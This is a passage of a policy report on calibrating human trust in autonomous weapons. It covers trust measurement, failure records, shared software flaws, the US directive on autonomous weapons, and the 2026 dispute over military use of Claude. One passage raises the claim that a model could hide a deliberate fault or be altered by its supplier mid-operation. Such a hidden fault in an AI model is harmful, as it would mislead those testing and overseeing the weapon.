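Instructors can also add too many failures to training. If one case in five goes wrong during training, trainees may learn to reject advice that is right 999 times in 1,000 in service. Instructors could reduce this risk by stating the real failure rate and placing the failures in the conditions where they occur in service, so that trainees learn when to doubt the system. Without that help, trainees may overcorrect, as people in the city-photograph experiment did.

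Crews also need practice at taking over, because a pilot or operator who has only watched a machine work may recognise a fault and still not know what to do about it. In 2009 the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots correctly identified the problem within 11 seconds, while the aircraft was still flying normally. They then made a series of errors that stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre attributes part of their confusion to displays and automated processes that were hard to understand.

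For planned strikes, commanders can leave enough time for checks by limiting the number of targets. Twenty reviewers working eight hours each, at 30 minutes per target, can check 320 targets in a day. If software generates 1,000, the commander can find 43 more reviewers, take about three days, or cut the average check to less than ten minutes. When software supplies so many targets, shorter checks are tempting because commanders can see the number of strikes immediately, while mistakes may take months to emerge.

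Missile defence leaves no time for that kind of review. The Department of Defense acknowledges that an operator with a very short time to respond may trust the system blindly or refuse to trust it, and adds little judgment either way. People have to do the checking beforehand, when they decide which tracks count as threats and where the system may fire. They had years to correct the broad criteria that led the system to mislabel the Tornado, while the operators had a minute to decide whether to fire.

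### Measuring what soldiers do with a system

In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* described as a pilot. One of its tasks is to develop standard ways of measuring whether soldiers' trust in an AI weapon is calibrated. An Army laboratory in New Jersey has done this work, and *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory's methods.

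The researchers collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events. The first was a tabletop wargame in which 13 soldiers planned attacks without robots, and then with the armed drones and four-legged robots the Army might have in 2030 and 2040. Later events included demonstrations, three weeks of mock combat by day and night, and live firing. Researchers lived alongside units for a month, fixed body cameras and audio recorders to soldiers, and filmed them as they planned missions, fought and reviewed the results. They also repeated a trust questionnaire at several stages to see whether answers changed after training and again after missions.

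Existing questionnaires came mostly from studies of civilians, so the laboratory wrote its own with advice from experienced soldiers. The questions included whether a soldier would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy" for tasks such as providing covering fire or avoiding friendly fire. When the researchers analysed which answers tended to go together, they found groups of questions about whether the device followed the mission plan, how dangerous it was and how it compared with a soldier, plus a fourth group that made little sense. They concluded that this version might not clearly measure trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

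The live-fire event came closest to a test of calibration. Eighteen soldiers used a drone that dropped training rounds, and the researchers assigned them to three groups whose drones performed with different levels of success. Calibrated trust would be highest in the group with the best drone and lowest in the group with the worst. But the exercise ended when all three drones broke. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it could finish a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues reasonably call the breakages an important data point on trust, but the event produced little evidence about how trust changes with smaller differences in performance.

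The most useful data may come from a virtual battlefield, where the researchers recorded what 26 soldiers said about an armed drone and robot and how far they relied on them. The researchers based it on the terrain and mistakes they had seen in earlier events. They have not reported the results, and in 2025 they were still analysing data from the whole programme. CaTE has produced other guidance, such as *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025), on preparing data for AI systems, but it has not yet published evidence that any group of soldiers trusts a weapon too much, too little or about right.

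Even a good questionnaire could not show on its own whether trust is calibrated. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 938 people about facial recognition for policing and payments and proposed ranges for interpreting their trust scores. It treats complete trust as a warning sign and prefers a moderate to high score. But a moderately high score would still be far too high for a system that fails half the time.

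To measure calibration, researchers need to record the system's advice, the soldier's decision, the conditions and the correct answer. They can then compare how often soldiers accept good and bad advice in each condition. Exercises can provide this data because the organisers know which targets are real. In combat, the correct answer often remains unknown, and soldiers may resent a log that superiors could use against them.

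### Recording when crews leave a system off

Accident reports alone can make an army too cautious, because they mostly miss the deaths caused by not using a system. In the earlier invented example, leaving the system off causes an average of 0.06 extra deaths per familiar occasion, and using it causes an average of 0.20 per unfamiliar occasion. A crew that leaves it off on 300 familiar occasions and uses it on 50 unfamiliar ones therefore causes 18 extra deaths through disuse and ten through overuse. Investigators would study the deaths that occurred while the system was on, but might record the others as ordinary losses of war. They would then recommend more caution, although caution had already caused more of the deaths.

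A record of non-use would include each time a crew switched a system off, left it on stand-by or overrode it, with the reason and what happened next. It should also include the hours the system was available, because ten shutdowns in 20 hours is a far higher rate than ten in 2,000. Such records would help show whether a crew simply disliked the system or had a sound reason for leaving it off, such as the broken self-test on the Stark's Phalanx.

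The Navy's submarine force offers some evidence that careful safety work prevents losses. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. After the loss of USS Thresher in 1963, it began SUBSAFE, a programme that checks the design, materials, construction and testing of submarines. By 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under the programme. Scharre links records like this to organisations that study near-accidents as well as accidents, but doubts that many armed forces could apply such strict standards to all their autonomous weapons. Submarines are few and expensive, whereas an army may buy cheap drones by the thousand.

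Recording also has risks. If commanders punish crews for switching a system off, crews will leave it on when they should not. Each extra form also takes time from people who may already have too little of it.

### When one flaw is in every weapon

Scharre argues that because testing can never remove every fault, armies must also limit the damage a weapon could do before anyone can stop it. He calls this its damage potential, which depends on the weapon's explosive power, ammunition, speed and range, on where it operates, and on how long it takes before a person can intervene.

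He compares two existing weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long. If the same software fault made both mistake a friendly radar for an enemy one, the Harpy would be far more likely to find a friendly radar to attack. A reusable drone with the same fault and several missiles could keep attacking friendly radars until it ran out of missiles.

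The danger is greater when many weapons run the same software, because one flaw can make them all fail at once. In a hypothetical army of 1,000 weapons, each has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, so ten fail per day on average, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the daily number will almost always be close to ten. But if a single shared flaw causes them, all 1,000 weapons fail together on one day in 100, and none fail on the other 99. The F-22s at the date line had a shared flaw, and all of them failed on the same flight.

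People also make fatal mistakes, but Scharre thinks their variety limits the damage, because thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. This is less reassuring when soldiers share training, orders and information. Officers who each spend 20 seconds approving names from one list will repeat many of the same errors. UNIDIR also doubts that teaming people with machines is enough to prevent accidents, because automation can add to operators' workload and leave them struggling to understand what the machine is doing.

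Armies can reduce damage potential by limiting a weapon's flight time, area and ammunition, or by requiring a new human decision after each attack. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College study, makes restriction one of four principles for using autonomous weapons. An army could also install an update on a few units first, so that a new flaw would not affect every unit at once. Each measure has a military drawback. A drone that must return after ten minutes may miss its target, and an army that delays updating half its missile defences may leave them with a fault it already knows how to fix.

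### Whether waiting for proof is under-trust

If an army waits for 300,000 clean trials before using a weapon, people may die whom the weapon would have saved. Tate makes a version of this objection, arguing that the use of some systems will soon be limited by people's ability to show that the systems are trustworthy, not by the systems themselves. He compares them to early bridges, which engineers could often build before they could calculate how much weight the bridges would hold.

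How much evidence an army needs before using a system depends on the danger of not using it. Suppose a missile would kill 20 people at an undefended base, and a defence system would stop nine in ten missiles, saving 18 lives per attack on average. The system has completed 1,670 trials without firing on a friendly aircraft, so at worst it might shoot down 0.18 percent of them, each with two people on board. Over 1,000 friendly flights, that would be 3.6 deaths. Even then, using the system saves lives if the chance of a missile attack during those flights is above 20 percent. With 300,000 such trials, the threshold would fall to about 0.1 percent. More evidence can therefore justify using the system against rarer threats, but a commander who expects an attack tomorrow does not need to wait for more trials.

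What engineers know before testing can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that a system's failure rate is one in 100,000, and think that otherwise it is one in 1,000. After 1,670 trials without a failure, they should be 98 percent sure of the lower rate. But if the alternative were one in 10,000, the same trials would raise their confidence only to 91 percent. To guard against wishful thinking, some researchers consider all the assumptions that fit what the engineers know and use the one that gives the least confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that this method could make the amount of testing needed for self-driving cars feasible if confidence in them was already fairly high. Engineers could justify such confidence more easily in Auto GCAS, which relies on known physics and a stored map, than in a program that recognises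 people.

The best reply to the objection is that limited use can produce the missing evidence. The Department of Defense recommends certifying an autonomous system for particular tasks first and adding others as it improves, much as trainees earn qualifications. Researchers on self-driving vehicles have developed a similar approach, in which safe operation on a small scale justifies the next, larger stage. An army that started from 1,670 clean trials and doubled the total at each stage would pass 300,000 in eight stages, but at the upper bound on the failure rate it would risk three failures in each. To limit that risk to 0.3 failures per stage, it could add only a tenth to the total each time and would need 55 stages.

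The plan works only if the early stages resemble the later ones. A year of good performance over open water is weak evidence of how a weapon would perform over a port. The Department of Defense also suggests plotting a system's failures over time to predict when it will be good enough, but warns that most models for doing this leave out changes in the environment.

An army can gather some evidence without risking anyone by letting the software record what it would have attacked while people make the decisions. These records show where the software mislabels targets, but not how crews would respond to its advice or how an enemy would adapt to the weapon. To learn those things, the army eventually has to use the weapon. Russia's use of test drones in Zaporizhzhia was also limited, but it put the city's residents at risk. To avoid this, an army should start with uncrewed targets, such as incoming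 missiles and drones, in places where a mistake would hit nobody.

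## Who decides that a weapon is dependable enough

Even with good evidence about a weapon, someone has to decide whether it is dependable enough to use. In the United States, the Pentagon decides under Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and the dispute went to court. The two sides disagreed about whether such models are dependable enough, but they disagreed even more about who should decide.

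### What the directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires approval from three senior officials for most new autonomous weapons, both before formal development and before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

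Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request an operator's input. Before fielding, the officials check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves, that its display shows operators the system's status, and that someone will watch for changes in how and where the armed forces use it. Such monitoring might have alerted the Army in 1991 that crews were running Patriot for days at a time.

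A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Smaller changes still require testing.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It assigns the under secretary for research to oversee work on minimum standards of risk and reliability. Its glossary says that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and does not mean never attacking. This is reasonable, because a defence that never fires also gets people killed, but it leaves the Pentagon to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

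### Human judgment without approval of each target

The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which may then operate alone. A person therefore does not have to approve each target. A US government paper from 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons and situations.

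*New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objects that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive makes clear what level of human judgment is appropriate. The criticism is fair, because almost any officer who launches a weapon has made some judgment about where and when to use it. Other requirements in the directive are harder to meet. For example, reviewers must verify that the weapon's design and intended use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A plan to send drones to destroy everything they encounter, as a Ukrainian manufacturer reportedly did, would be difficult to defend on that point.

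### Weapons that skip the senior review

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review but not from testing. The table shows how the directive's rules apply to systems like those in the earlier cases.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode, defending a crewed ship | No | Supervised local defence against incoming weapons |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base from ballistic missiles | No | The same |
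| Drone that steers itself into a vehicle its pilot has picked | No | A person selected the target |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank of a certain model | Yes | A person selected only a type of target |
| Software that only proposes targets | No | Probably not a weapon system |

The exemption for local defence makes sense against fast missile attacks, but it also covers the automatic mode in which Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003.

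The gap for targeting software may matter more. If a program lists a school as a military building and an officer approves the strike without checking, the directive's review of autonomous weapons would not have covered the program. Other Pentagon rules on AI and the laws of war still apply.

### Waivers and a promised rewrite

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing. Congress now requires the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver, report changes to the directive within 30 days, and send a yearly report through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These requirements partly answer the Harvard clinic's complaint about a lack of transparency, but the information goes to legislators rather than the public.

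*National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the public one.

### Fewer people to check the tests

The directive gives an important role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the armed services that buy weapons. The director sets standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes, and judges whether the results justify confidence.

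In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous staff. In his memorandum, he described some of its work as redundant and not required by law, and argued that this work slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to properly oversee important programmes.

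The official reason is persuasive only if the office mostly repeated tests that the services had already done well. The services test the weapons they want to buy, and an outside check is most useful when they leave a known fault uncorrected, as the Army did before 2003 after its own tests showed that Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles.

More cuts may follow. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon is also expanding the organisations that buy and use these weapons. In July Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to create a portfolio manager for unmanned systems, according to Williams (2026) in *Under new management*. In October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and on 2 December Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term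 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials had set deadlines for defining it. If fewer testers had to oversee more weapons, each weapon would get less attention.

### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, including in Maven during the Iran war. Anthropic's terms prohibited them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two.

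Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the company's limit on weapons as a judgment about present technology. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), he accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but said that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". In January he had told the Pentagon by email that the company's proposals came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the military runs operations.

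Anthropic was concerned about more than reliability. The company said that giving up its essential limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and in a January essay Amodei called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Better test results might therefore have changed the company's position on weapons without ending the dispute.

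### What the Pentagon insisted on

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account of a meeting on 24 February, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. Three days later he publicly demanded "full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

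Hegseth's position did not depend on Claude being ready to choose targets. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude, or any other frontier model, inside an autonomous weapon, so the two sides were arguing about whether to permit a possible future use. Neither side appears to have published an error rate for Claude in choosing targets.

The Pentagon had a practical objection to letting a supplier set limits. In a court declaration, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception. A crew with a minute to stop a missile could not wait for that call. But the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage limits. Those limits were only contractual, because the company had no technical means to enforce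 them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

Even with a right to "any lawful use", the directive would still have barred an officer from putting an untested model into a weapon. But the Pentagon can rewrite or waive much of the directive, so accepting that term meant relying on the Pentagon to judge whether a model was reliable. Anthropic's restriction would have kept that judgment with the company, at least for its own model. Neither arrangement would have given the decision to an independent body.

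### The supplier as a risk

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a "supply-chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems.

In a memorandum justifying the decision, Michael argued that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Both sides argued that people could not fully rely on the model, Anthropic because it feared the model would make mistakes and Michael because he feared what Anthropic might do to it.

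The evidence in the California case did not support the fear of remote interference. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot change the model or shut it down, and the model does not change by itself. The Pentagon and the companies that host Claude test each new version before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. Such tests could miss a deliberately hidden fault, just as they can miss any other rare flaw. But the government conceded that in this respect Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

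### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that the designation was arbitrary. The evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying "we are very close here" about a new contract. Lin acknowledged that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

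The other designation, as Lawfare's Roger Parloff explained, rested on a separate statute and went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that, at a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify the designation. On 25 September the panel ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority reasoned that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

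On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

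The judges were deciding whether Hegseth could lawfully exclude the company, so neither ruling settles whether Claude could choose targets safely. The appeals court's reasoning is still relevant to who decides that question, because it leaves the secretary wide discretion to weigh the risks of a new technology.

### What Congress and the president have done

The June presidential memorandum also took the Pentagon's side. It requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their products, and makes the military chain of command accountable for how it uses AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

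In the same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. Liang reports that the draft would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon keep records of how it selected targets. These requirements may be hard to meet with drones that have no radio link.

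The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help expose too much trust, but not cases where crews left a useful system switched off. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer, Liang was unsure whether the Senate's rules would survive in the final law.

### The draft text at the United Nations

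Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. The United States does not support a ban. The version of the chair's draft that circulated in May 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", realistic testing, and limits on what a weapon can target and where and how long it can operate so that its users can anticipate its effects. Negotiators were still working on the text in 2026.

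In practice, the draft's demands on reliability and predictability resemble those of the American directive. The main difference is that the draft uses the word "control", while American policy requires judgment but not direct control of the weapon. Like the directive, the draft gave no maximum failure rate, and each government would test its own weapons. The draft was less strict than the Red Cross proposal, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, no matter how reliable the weapons are.

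### What each side knows and wants

A good decision about whether a weapon is dependable enough needs knowledge from both the developer and the commander. The developer knows how the model was built and where it tends to fail, while the commander knows the mission and what harm could come from going without the weapon.

In a hypothetical example, an average of 0.02 soldiers die per mission without an autonomous weapon and none die with it, but each failure of the weapon kills four civilians. Using it reduces total deaths only if it fails on fewer than 0.5 percent of missions. The developer can better estimate the failure rate, while the commander can better estimate how many soldiers would die without the weapon.

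Those deciding whether to use a weapon may also weigh deaths differently. Suppose that using it would save lives overall if it failed on 0.4 percent of missions, but cause more deaths if it failed on 0.8 percent. At the lower rate, a company that fears blame might count deaths caused by its product twice and reject the weapon. At the higher rate, a commander who gives a foreign civilian's life half the weight of a soldier's would still use it.

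Companies usually gain by exaggerating what their products can do, so a supplier who admits that its product is not ready is somewhat credible. Anthropic put an agreement worth up to $200 million at risk. But it also markets itself as concerned with safety, and a public refusal could help that reputation. Its warning is therefore useful evidence, but it can't replace testing the product.

Commanders are under pressure because they answer for their soldiers' deaths and for the success of the mission. Before the strike on the school in Minab, they reportedly bypassed warnings about old data to supply targets quickly. Testers are biased too, because they may be blamed for a fault they miss but are seldom blamed for lives lost while a good weapon waits for approval.

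Punishing a company that sets limits could also make other companies less willing to report problems. Suppose half of all suppliers know of a serious flaw in their models. If all of those suppliers reported it, the Pentagon could conclude that a silent supplier knew of none. If only one in ten did, a silent supplier would still have a 47 percent chance of knowing about a flaw. The Pentagon would learn almost nothing from silence, much as the Gettysburg's crew learned little from a missing IFF reply.

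A company can have a duty to warn without having a right to refuse. The Pentagon could require suppliers to disclose their test results and known failures, and protect them from retaliation for doing so, while keeping the final decision for itself. It would still need people with no stake in the sale or the mission to check those disclosures, but it has cut the office best placed to do that.
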